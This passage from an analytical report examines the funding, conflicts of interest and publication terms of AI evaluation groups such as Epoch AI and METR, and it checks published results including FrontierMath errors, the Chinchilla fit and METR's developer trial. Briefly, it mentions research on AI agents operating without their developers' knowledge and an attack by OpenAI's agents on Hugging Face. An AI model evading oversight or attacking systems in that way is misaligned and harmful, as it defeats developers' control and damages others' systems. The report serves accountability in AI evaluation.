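The table combines Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, with the Fund because he finances grants it recommends. The list leaves out donations below $70,000 and gives no amount for Schmidt Sciences. It also excludes what clients pay, so Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch AI's total income must be lower than 96%.

Epoch AI has recently become more dependent on Coefficient Giving, whose grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 was almost as large as all its earlier grants to Epoch AI combined ($25.1 million). However, only about $3.4 million of the donor's money has a specified purpose, mostly a public tracker of data centres. A general grant gives the donor less influence over individual projects than a grant for a named project does, and the donor's main power is to decide whether to renew it.

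Epoch AI also works for several of the companies whose models it compares, and for investors who may trade on its findings:

| Client | Work listed by Epoch AI |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | FrontierMath (2024/25), data audit and *Open Problems* verifier (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | joint report (2024/25), model evaluations (2025), test of its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath (2026) |
| xAI | model evaluations (2025) |
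| Anthropic | small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |
| Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund | consultations (2025/26) |
| Sequoia Capital Global Equities | research on reinforcement learning (2025) |

Epoch AI does not publish the prices of its client engagements, and it may omit those worth less than $30,000 from its disclosures. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors do not subsidise its clients, and it spends any profit mainly on public research. Having several competing clients makes it less dependent on any one of them. But they all work in AI or invest in it, so Epoch AI could still worry about its reputation with the industry as a whole.

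When Epoch AI chooses clients, it asks whether it will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs". This question was not on a similar list that Sevilla published in 2025. Epoch AI weighs it alongside other considerations, so it can still accept contracts without that independence, and the question does not cover private advice. Epoch AI has also committed to disclosing industry sponsorship and agreements that give companies access to data. The FrontierMath contract shows why both editorial independence and disclosure are necessary. It left Epoch AI free to publish scores that OpenAI might dislike, but let OpenAI decide when the public learned who had paid.

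Epoch AI also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. It argues that any gains would give it more to spend in the situations where its work matters most. This makes sense as a hedge, because fast progress in AI would probably raise both share prices and demand for independent analysis. But it also lets Epoch AI profit from growth in the industry it measures. A single report is unlikely to move a large chip company's share price much. A bigger problem is that outsiders cannot check for conflicts, because the funding page does not list the companies, the size of the holdings, or any rule about trading before a publication.

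### METR's rules on money

METR's rules on industry money are stricter than Epoch AI's. METR bans gifts from AI company employees, including donations that they direct. For example, an employee cannot put money into an account at another charity and then recommend that the charity give it to METR.

METR used to be less strict. In *FYI*, an earlier fundraising post, METR was open to donations from AI company employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR itself gave these donations as an example of a conflicting incentive. It also said it needed so much money because AI companies were offering very high pay. To judge those companies' increasingly complex safety arguments, it wanted to hire people who might otherwise work for them.

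METR has since raised far more money. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, more than all of Epoch AI's listed donations since 2022. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has nevertheless said that it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

METR's donors are more varied than Epoch AI's. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR also lists as donors the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its main page does not give amounts for each donor, so readers can't calculate from it how much METR depends on the largest one.

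AI companies do support METR in kind, by letting it use their models for free. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes this as an exchange in which METR gets free computing credits for helping to test models, but METR says some companies have given it free access even when it was not evaluating anything for them. Long tests of AI agents use many tokens, so METR's research would become more expensive if a company withdrew free access.

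Apollo Research, another nonprofit evaluator, which Marius Hobbhahn started after co-founding Epoch AI, takes the opposite approach to payment. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that the group generally asks AI companies to pay the market price for its work, following the model of larger and better-established industries. It refuses payment that depends on the result and takes no grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company cannot help evaluate it.

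Paid evaluators do not have to rely on donors, because their clients pay for the work. But they may still want the next contract, even if the fee for this one does not depend on the result. METR avoids that incentive but has a similar one, because it needs companies to keep granting it access.

### Who can change or stop a METR report?

METR says its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. Its most detailed disclosure is in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could operate without their developers' knowledge.

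The four companies could not veto the report, an improvement on earlier agreements that required METR to submit some evaluations for approval. They could redact or anonymise their own private information. Until a company had approved information for the report, it could also leave the project without public notice, so readers can't rule out that another company took part and then withdrew. If the companies with the worst results were the most likely to leave, the published findings would be too reassuring.

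METR wrote that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its decisions. It offered them the option to leave silently and objected to redactions only when they seemed important enough. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main findings. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, which a customer or regulator might want. METR stood by its conclusions, and readers can now allow for these choices.

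The terms have varied from one project to the next:

| METR's work | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| Some earlier evaluation reports | refuse approval |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, early 2026 | redact its own information or withdraw silently |
| Review of Anthropic's February risk report, May 2026 | veto publication |
| Investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents, August 2026 | redact |
| Employee-level access at Anthropic, October 2026 | ask for removal of narrow types of information |
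| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | redact any non-public information |

The August investigation followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, conducted the investigation with METR's Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk. According to MINT Research's *Inside the 1,200-agent operation that attacked Hugging Face* (2026), the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment and agreed in advance to answer seven questions. They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

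Anthropic's October agreement gives METR more freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture among the few things Anthropic can ask METR to remove. METR can tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. These terms did not cover METR's heavily redacted November assessment, which it had begun in August. Anthropic also has two lower tiers of outside evaluators. The middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, but the lowest, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, cannot. The phrase "independently evaluated by" doesn't tell readers which terms applied.

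Confidentiality also limits what METR's staff can say outside official reports. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) instructs them to base any comment about an AI company on public information only. They may discuss specific published results, but outside official communication they should not say that no company is close to performing a certain task. They should also avoid confirming that METR has no access to something, because if they denied having access to some models and refused to answer about others, people could guess which models METR was testing.

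The policy also identifies forecasting on public prediction markets as a way staff could leak inside information. Guarding against this is sensible, but it makes public forecasts less informative because some of the people who know most about unreleased models may have to stay out of the markets.

### Funding for the other groups

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has also received much of its known funding from Coefficient Giving, when it was called Open Philanthropy. FRI was granted $6.3 million over three years (Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting*) and $10.1 million over another three (Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute*, 2025). Two smaller grants funded specific projects, with $1.07 million for FRI's panel of AI experts (Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*) and $100,000 for a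 test of how well language models forecast (Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark*). The four grants total about $17.6 million.

A copy of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant table on Longterm Wiki shows $1,535,000 for the AI Futures Project in 2025, plus $500,000 in matching funds, with Jaan Tallinn as the source. The project's other main funder is an individual it does not name on its website, so outsiders can't check whether that person has a financial interest in an AI company.

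Such interests became controversial in September 2026, when the writer Kevin Bass claimed on social media that METR depended on money connected to Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without verifying it. Bass claimed that Anthropic shares held by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund the foundation Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that both support METR, which reviews Anthropic's safety.

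Moskovitz replied that his foundation owned all the shares and that he gained nothing personally. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, added that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving. Even if Moskovitz gains nothing personally, a foundation can give away more money when its shares rise. *Forbes* put the donated holding at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth up to $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei, the sister of Anthropic's chief executive.

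Bass's argument is weakest on METR. METR's list of more than a dozen funders does not include Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures, though METR says it has many others. Bass's concern applies more directly to Epoch AI and FRI, because their large grants from Coefficient Giving are public. Epoch AI also scores Anthropic's models against those of Anthropic's competitors.

It is also unclear which findings an Anthropic shareholder would want, since evidence of rapid progress could raise the company's value and evidence of poor safety could lower it. METR has published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports. Bass identified a possible motive but did not show that it had changed any result.

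### Staff ties and Mechanize

Several people at METR came from the companies it studies. METR's founder, Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. The economist Tom Cunningham came from OpenAI, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Former employees know how the companies work and which questions to ask. They may also hope to return, or have friends there, and no rule can remove those friendships. Some may also keep shares, a conflict that Apollo Research's recusal rule addresses.

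The groups also belong to a small community around AI safety. METR rents space in a Berkeley building alongside various AI safety organisations, and the AI Futures Project is one floor above. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project previously founded the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety, and his colleague Lauren Mangla worked at Constellation, an AI safety research centre. Frequent contact can help people catch one another's mistakes early, but it can also lead them to share assumptions that none of them question.

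Epoch AI's split with some of its staff in April 2025 shows that members of this community can disagree strongly. Besiroglu left to lead Mechanize, whose goal was the "full automation of all work" (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). It planned to build training data, simulated workplaces and benchmarks. Many critics objected to the goal. Others worried about the damage to Epoch AI's reputation, and even one of its directors posted a sarcastic comment, according to *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (Arab Times, 2025).

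The most specific objection is that the founders might have used what they learned at Epoch AI to build Mechanize. While they were there, Epoch AI ran pilots of benchmarks for software engineering and remote work, which are close to Mechanize's business. Donors who wanted the public to understand AI might therefore have helped train people who then set out to speed up its development. Many governments restrict what officials may do after leaving office for a similar reason. But researchers cannot unlearn their skills, and a rule broad enough to stop them from using those skills elsewhere would make it hard for a small nonprofit to hire anyone.

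Sevilla replied that Epoch AI does not exist to create companies, but that staff naturally sometimes leave to pursue their own ideas. If they want to make money from work they did there, Epoch AI may negotiate a fair price with them. That protects its data and software, though not its reputation. He also pointed out that another co-founder, Hobbhahn, had left for the opposite purpose. Hobbhahn's Apollo Research looks for dangerous behaviour in AI models.

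### Could one funder bias the questions?

A donor can influence research by choosing which studies to fund, without asking anyone to change a result. Suppose a donor believes AI will advance quickly and could be very dangerous. It has more reason to pay for data on chips, data centres and the best models' abilities than for a study of companies that tried AI and gave up. Even if every published number were correct, the public would then see more evidence of rapid progress than of slow progress. Rechecking the numbers would not reveal this bias, because the missing evidence would have come from studies that nobody carried out.

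Donors' interests seem to shape the work. Open Philanthropy described one of FRI's main grants as support for using forecasting to improve public policy and "reduce existential risk", and it funded the expert panel from its programme on the risks of advanced AI. METR's mission is to find evidence that helps the world avoid catastrophic mistakes. These groups might have chosen the same questions anyway, since people who worry about AI are likely to both start such groups and donate to them. The evidence would be no more balanced in that case, although the donors would be less responsible for the bias.

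Epoch AI replies that its staff disagree about whether progress in AI will be good for the world, and that the organisation takes no side. It does not lobby or recommend policies, and it accepts projects that could speed up AI as well as ones that could slow it down. Public statements by its staff support the claim that they disagree. In 2025, one founder said that on balance he favoured faster development and was not very worried about a violent takeover by AI. This defence is harder to apply to the AI Futures Project, which recommends policies to the US government and so has an interest in making the danger seem urgent. However, its staff may recommend those policies because of what they predict.

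METR argues that independent funding lets it follow the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. It has published at least one prominent result that fits poorly with the view that AI is progressing rapidly, a 2025 trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The trial is good evidence that METR will publish unwelcome results, but weaker evidence about the choice of questions, because outsiders cannot tell from one study which others METR or its donors passed over. The groups could help by publishing the proposals they failed to get funded.

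## What happens when published results are checked again?

A group that is free of its funders' influence can still publish wrong numbers. Epoch AI has found serious errors in its own mathematics benchmark and in a well-known formula from the AI company DeepMind. It also measured a much lower score for OpenAI's o3 model than OpenAI had announced. METR tested programmers' belief that AI speeds them up. Each check required more than the headline number, such as the underlying data, the test problems or a comparison group.

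### Errors in FrontierMath

A program marks each answer to a FrontierMath problem as right or wrong. If the official answer is wrong, or the problem leaves out a necessary assumption, a model can do the mathematics correctly and still get no credit.

Early human reviews suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correcting, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath* reports that second reviewers looked at 35 problems and found two wrong answers, six cases of missing assumptions and two problems that were too easy to guess. The early figure may have counted only wrong answers, since two out of 35 is close to one in 20. If no problem had more than one fault, ten of the 35 were faulty, or 29%. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 15% to 45%.

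Epoch AI planned more expert review and larger rewards for people who reported errors, but the full extent of the problem emerged only in 2026. On 11 May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, but wanted people to review them thoroughly before it changed any scores. It released version 2 on 12 June. The changes listed in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) cover 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%:

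| | Tiers 1–3 (undergraduate to advanced graduate level) | Tier 4 (research level) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |

The final share is higher than the one-third that Epoch AI announced in May. Either the later review found errors that the first had missed, or Epoch AI also counted less serious errors.

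OpenAI appears to have paid for at least part of this work, since Epoch AI lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 projects for the company. OpenAI also funded the benchmark itself, under terms that caused a dispute in 2025. It had an interest in the audit's outcome because its models could gain from corrections. But a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had the highest scores on version 2 in June, solving 87% of Tiers 1–3 and 88% of Tier 4, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to June 13, 2026* (2026). That makes it less likely that the audit simply favoured OpenAI, though it doesn't rule out a smaller bias.

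### How the corrections changed scores

The same newsletter reports that the Tier 4 score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 35% to 73%. Correcting the problems could explain almost all of this rise, but only if nearly everything went the model's way. Leaving aside the two public problems, Tier 4 had 48 problems in version 1 and has 41 in version 2:

1. A score of 35% on 48 problems means that the model solved about 17.
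2. If the seven removed problems were all ones it had failed, its score rises to 17 out of 41, or 41%.
3. If it had also failed all 12 corrected problems and now solved every one, its score rises to 29 out of 41, or 71%.

That is close to the best case, so some of the rise may have come from luck or other differences between the two runs. A model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, by Epoch AI, reports that when the group ran the earlier GPT-5.4 ten more times on Tier 4, one run solved a problem that no model had solved before.

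The errors also limited how high a model could score on version 1. If faulty problems never earned credit, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only 57% on Tiers 1–3. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 50% would then mean that it had solved nearly nine in ten of the sound problems. The real limit was probably somewhat higher, because a model could sometimes guess the intended meaning of a badly worded problem.

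This ceiling may have misled Epoch AI about the limits of the models. In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to estimate how many problems models could solve if they had many attempts. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run in the study had solved. The remaining problems may have been too hard, but wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern, because a model would get no credit for the right answer however many times it gave it.

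According to Digital Applied, Epoch AI reported that the models ranked in a similar order on version 2, but all scored higher. The gaps between models changed, though. Google's AI co-mathematician, a system built for mathematical research, had led GPT-5.5 by about 13 points on Tier 4, but led by only about three on version 2. That is a difference of about one problem, since each problem on the new Tier 4 is worth 2.4 points. The earlier comparison was also unfair because Google's system had run without the computation limits that applied to other models.

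People who used FrontierMath to compare models were therefore usually right about which was better at mathematics, but they were often badly wrong if they quoted a score as the share of hard mathematics that AI could do. Forecasters more often need to measure a model's level than to rank models, because they need to know how far a model is from some required level.

The audit's method could also have left a bias in version 2. If an AI reviewer notices errors mainly by solving a problem and getting a different answer from the official one, it will find errors mostly in problems that AI can already solve. Errors in harder problems would remain, and later models that could solve those problems would lose credit for correct answers. The reviewer would also tend to miss errors where models made the same mistake as the human author. The human review might have caught some of these errors, but people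 given a model's list of suspicious problems tend to check those first.

### What the holdout set could not detect

FrontierMath's holdout set guards against a different problem, a model memorising solutions. In March 2026, before the corrections, Epoch AI used it to check GPT-5.4 Pro:

| | OpenAI has the solutions | OpenAI does not have the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

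Epoch AI found that neither difference was statistically significant, and the two were in opposite directions. The Tier 4 comparison is the stricter test because OpenAI has neither the held-out questions nor their solutions. But it covers only 20 held-out problems and 28 others, so moderate memorisation could have gone unnoticed.

The comparison showed no clear sign of memorisation, but about four in ten of the problems had errors. A holdout set can't reveal wrong answers if they are equally common in both groups of problems, so someone has to work through the mathematics again to find them.

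Even a correct problem can fail to test what its author intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known about the paper. Finding it is a useful skill, but not the mathematical research skill that Tier 4 is supposed to measure.

### OpenAI's o3 score

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath. When OpenAI released the model in April 2025, Epoch AI ran its own test, and o3 scored about 10%, Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3*.

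The gap does not show that OpenAI invented its figure, because nearly everything about the test had changed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* gives several possible reasons:

- OpenAI used an early version of the benchmark with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.
- The released model was different from the one that OpenAI had tested in December. ARC Prize, which had tested the earlier version on its own benchmark, said the released versions were all smaller.
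- Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released model faster and better suited to practical use.

OpenAI may also have given the model better tools or more computing time. Epoch AI had suggested both explanations when it found a similar gap for o3-mini, a smaller model. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* puts OpenAI's score for o3-mini at 32%, whereas Epoch AI had measured 11%.

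The change of problems can't account for the whole gap. A quarter of 180 problems is about 45. If the larger set included all 45, and the released o3 solved them but none of the added problems, it would have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. Epoch AI's result was well below that, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The released model must have been weaker, or have had less help, than the one OpenAI tested.

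In the discussion below that post, a commenter from Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI's o3 announcement contained two very different results, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. The lower one matches Epoch AI's measurement. The commenter did not know how OpenAI got the higher score, but was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model. The announcement was therefore misleading mainly because most people remembered the higher number.

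Epoch AI could run this check because it had the problems and OpenAI was selling a version of o3. It could not repeat the original test because OpenAI never released the December model. Its result is therefore better evidence of how the version on sale performed than of whether OpenAI reported its own test accurately. ARC Prize handled the same difficulty by relabelling its earlier o3 scores as results for "o3-preview".

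Both FrontierMath scores probably understate what the models could do, because they came from the uncorrected problems. Getting a corrected score for the December version would require running it again.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

Epoch AI had a harder time checking the Chinchilla scaling law, because it had neither the data nor the models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They asked how a developer with a fixed amount of training compute should divide it between a larger model and more training data. Their answer, named after a model called Chinchilla, influenced how other companies trained models.

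DeepMind used three methods to find the answer. The third fitted a formula to the results of several hundred training runs:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, N is the model's number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the loss that a larger model or more data could still remove, and α and β set how quickly those terms shrink.

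Researchers can use these estimates to calculate how best to divide compute between model size and data. The best number of parameters grows in proportion to compute raised to the power β / (α + β). If that exponent is one half, model size and data should grow at the same rate. DeepMind's first two methods gave exponents of about 0.50 and 0.49, but the third gave about 0.46, which favours smaller models trained on more data.

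In April 2024, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Josh You of Epoch AI published *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*. DeepMind had not released the data behind the formula, but its paper included a chart with a point for each training run. The chart file stored the exact position and colour of every point. The positions gave the model sizes and training compute, and the colours gave the losses. Epoch AI could then find the number of tokens by dividing compute by six times the number of parameters. It recovered 245 runs, left out five outliers, and fitted the same formula again:

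| | DeepMind's third method | Epoch AI's new fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Exponent for the best model size | about 0.46 | about 0.51 |

The new exponent agrees with DeepMind's first two methods. For the compute used on Chinchilla, DeepMind's third method implied a model with about 40 billion parameters, trained on about 60 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's fit implies roughly 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

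The narrow confidence intervals were another sign of a mistake. DeepMind reported a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent. The width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, and Epoch AI calculated that one this narrow would require more than 600,000 runs. DeepMind had probably used fewer than 500, so its interval was at least 35 times too narrow (√(600,000 / 500) ≈ 35). Readers could have suspected a mistake without seeing any data, since the exponents from the other two methods were far outside the range.

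Borgeaud accepted Epoch AI's analysis and explained that the program searching for the best values had stopped too early. DeepMind had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program treated further improvements as negligible. Stopping early can also explain the narrow interval. The researchers estimated uncertainty by repeating the fit on random samples of the runs. If the search always stopped soon after it started, the answers would be close together even if the data were consistent with a much wider range.

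DeepMind's main practical advice still held because it relied on all three methods, and two of them were sound. The error mattered most to researchers who copied the published formula into their own calculations. Epoch AI's reconstruction had weaknesses, since it covered only the runs in the chart and reading losses from colours is imprecise. DeepMind's explanation strongly confirms the error because it came from the people who had the original code and data.

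### METR's trial with programmers

METR's 2025 trial checked a common belief rather than a published number. Programmers said that AI tools saved them a lot of time, but they couldn't see how long a task they finished with AI would have taken without it, so METR used random assignment to make the comparison. Joel Becker, Nate Rush, Beth Barnes and David Rein described the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

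METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, recorded their screens, and used their estimates to adjust for differences in task difficulty.

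| | Effect of allowing AI on working time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast before the trial | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| METR's measurement | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time. This is reasonable evidence of some slowdown, though its size remains uncertain, and stronger evidence against the time savings that everyone had predicted.

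Critics fairly objected to applying the result more widely. These programmers knew their projects very well, so an AI model could help them less than it would help a newcomer. The projects had high standards and averaged more than a million lines of code, and many participants had little experience with Cursor. METR itself warned that the result might not apply to other programmers or later tools.

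### Why METR changed the trial

METR began a new round in August 2025 with newer tools and more people, and reported the results in February 2026 in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. For the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new recruits, tasks took an estimated 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

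METR did not trust these figures, because the programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join for that reason, and 30–50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have made these programmers harder to recruit.

Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Suppose that all tasks take equally long without AI, and that AI halves the time for half of them and doesn't change the rest. The true average saving is 25%. If programmers keep half of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, only a third of the remaining tasks benefit, and even a perfectly run trial would measure a saving of about 17%.

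Measuring time had also become harder. A programmer can now give one task to an AI agent and work on another while it runs. If each task takes an hour, the programmer finishes both in one hour, but adding up the times gives two hours.

METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but considered its data weak evidence about the size of the change. Its ideas for future studies included running shorter trials, choosing the tasks itself, and assigning each programmer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Each has a drawback. For example, if METR chooses the tasks, programmers can't hold back the ones AI helps with most, but they also can't draw on the detailed knowledge of their own projects that made the first trial realistic.

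METR did not retract the 2025 result when it redesigned the study, and the result still stands as a measurement of 16 people using the tools of early 2025. After the redesign, though, it was a poor guide to AI's effect in 2026, and METR had no equally reliable number to replace it.

### How to read a correction

A published correction is evidence of an error, and also that someone looked for errors, found one and made it public. The number of corrections therefore says little by itself about how accurate a group is. The following groups are imaginary, and each has published 100 results:

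| | Wrong results | Share of errors found and published | Corrections | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| Group B | 40 | 20% | 8 | 32 |
| Group C | 40 | 0% | 0 | 40 |

Groups A and B have the same number of corrections, but B has 16 times as many errors left. Group C is the worst, but it looks best to someone who counts only corrections.

How an error came to light helps to distinguish such groups. Epoch AI reviewed all of FrontierMath, so its figure of 42% is an estimate of how common errors were. A single error that a reader happens to notice gives no such estimate. It also matters who found the mistake. METR corrected its own regularisation error in its time horizons, while DeepMind learned of its mistake from Epoch AI. The error in a graph linked to *AI 2027* is another public case.

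Speed matters too, because people use a wrong number until someone corrects it. The Chinchilla error went uncorrected for about two years. Epoch AI completed the original FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 in February 2025 and released the corrected version more than 15 months later, after making smaller repairs in the meantime. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that several models had correctly answered a public example problem as written, but the problem contained a mistake. Epoch AI fixed the wording and gave the benchmark a new version number so readers could tell which scores came from which version.

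Other published results, such as METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic and many of Epoch AI's compute estimates, are much harder to check, so a lack of corrections is only weak evidence that they are right.

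## How can a forecast be tested?

Other researchers can recheck a published measurement straight away, but they have to wait for events to check a forecast. Even then, they can check it only if the forecaster stated what would happen, by when, and how likely it was.

### What a testable forecast needs

A testable forecast has a deadline, a probability or range, and rules, fixed in advance, for deciding the answer. Forecasters call this decision the question's resolution. A prediction that "AI will soon become dangerously autonomous" has no deadline, probability or agreed test. In late 2024, AI Digest opened a survey about AI in 2025 with more specific questions. One of them, copied on Metaculus, asked whether OpenAI would report, by 31 December 2025, an AI system that scored "Medium" or higher on model autonomy before safeguards, and the answer was yes.

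Using OpenAI's own report to resolve the question made the answer easy to find, but it also meant that respondents were partly forecasting what OpenAI would choose to publish. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the survey's results, some respondents lowered their forecasts because they thought OpenAI had a reason to underreport risks.

Good rules can still fail if the categories or benchmarks they rely on change. The survey had a similar question about persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so the organisers had to leave it unresolved. In July 2025, halfway through the forecast period, the developers of OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, replaced or altered most of the tasks.

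It also matters when someone makes a forecast. Ajeya Cotra registered her answers on 13 December 2024, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. A week later, OpenAI announced o3's record FrontierMath score, which gave later respondents a large advantage. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* therefore gives separate rankings for the 138 people who answered before o3 and the 275 who answered after it.

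Someone also has to choose the scoring method and decide how the questions resolved. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project did both for the survey, so he kept his own entry anonymous. Some of his colleagues competed under their own names. The organisers published their reasons for each resolution, so outsiders can check whether Lifland's decisions were fair.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Testing this takes many questions. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 80 unrelated events a 70% probability. With good calibration, about 56 of them should happen, but the number could easily be anywhere from 48 to 64 by chance. Since 48 is 60% of 80, even 80 questions are barely enough to distinguish a true rate of 70%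 from one of 60%.

A forecaster can be well calibrated but uninformative. If half of 100 events happen, someone who gave each a 50% chance was perfectly calibrated but didn't show which events were more likely. Another forecaster might give a 90% chance to 50 of the events, 45 of which happen, and a 10% chance to the other 50, five of which happen. The second forecaster is equally well calibrated and far more informative.

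The Brier score measures both qualities at once:

Brier score = average of (p − outcome)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Always answering 50% gives 0.25, while the more informative forecaster above scores 0.09. Some researchers use a different scale. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) doubles the squared difference, so a 50% forecast scores 0.5. Scores on different sets of questions aren't directly comparable because some questions are harder, so researchers often compare each forecaster with other people who answered the same question.

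The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. If someone believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p*, the expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster's statement affects only the last term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.30 by saying 100%. If the rule used the plain difference instead of its square, they would expect 0.42 by honestly saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%, so exaggerating would improve the expected score.

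The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper. It penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 for that question but an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

A small change to a proper scoring rule can reward people for misreporting what they believe. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes such a flaw in Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, which weighted people's Brier scores by how much of a question's lifetime they had taken part in. Suppose a question is due to run for 100 days. If the event happens after ten days, the question ends and anyone who forecast throughout those ten days gets full weight. If the event never happens, the same ten days get only a tenth of the weight. A high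 early forecast therefore helps a person's score much more if it is right than it hurts if it is wrong. In an extreme case, someone who believed that an event had a 1% chance would do best by entering 100%. The paper does not claim that forecasters do this deliberately.

### Three forecasts about OpenAI

AI Digest's survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in several areas by the end of 2025. Three of these questions resolved, all as yes:

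| OpenAI's rating would rise for | Median forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.1600 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, from medium to high | 30% | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.4900 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225 |
| **Mean Brier score** | | **0.2575** |

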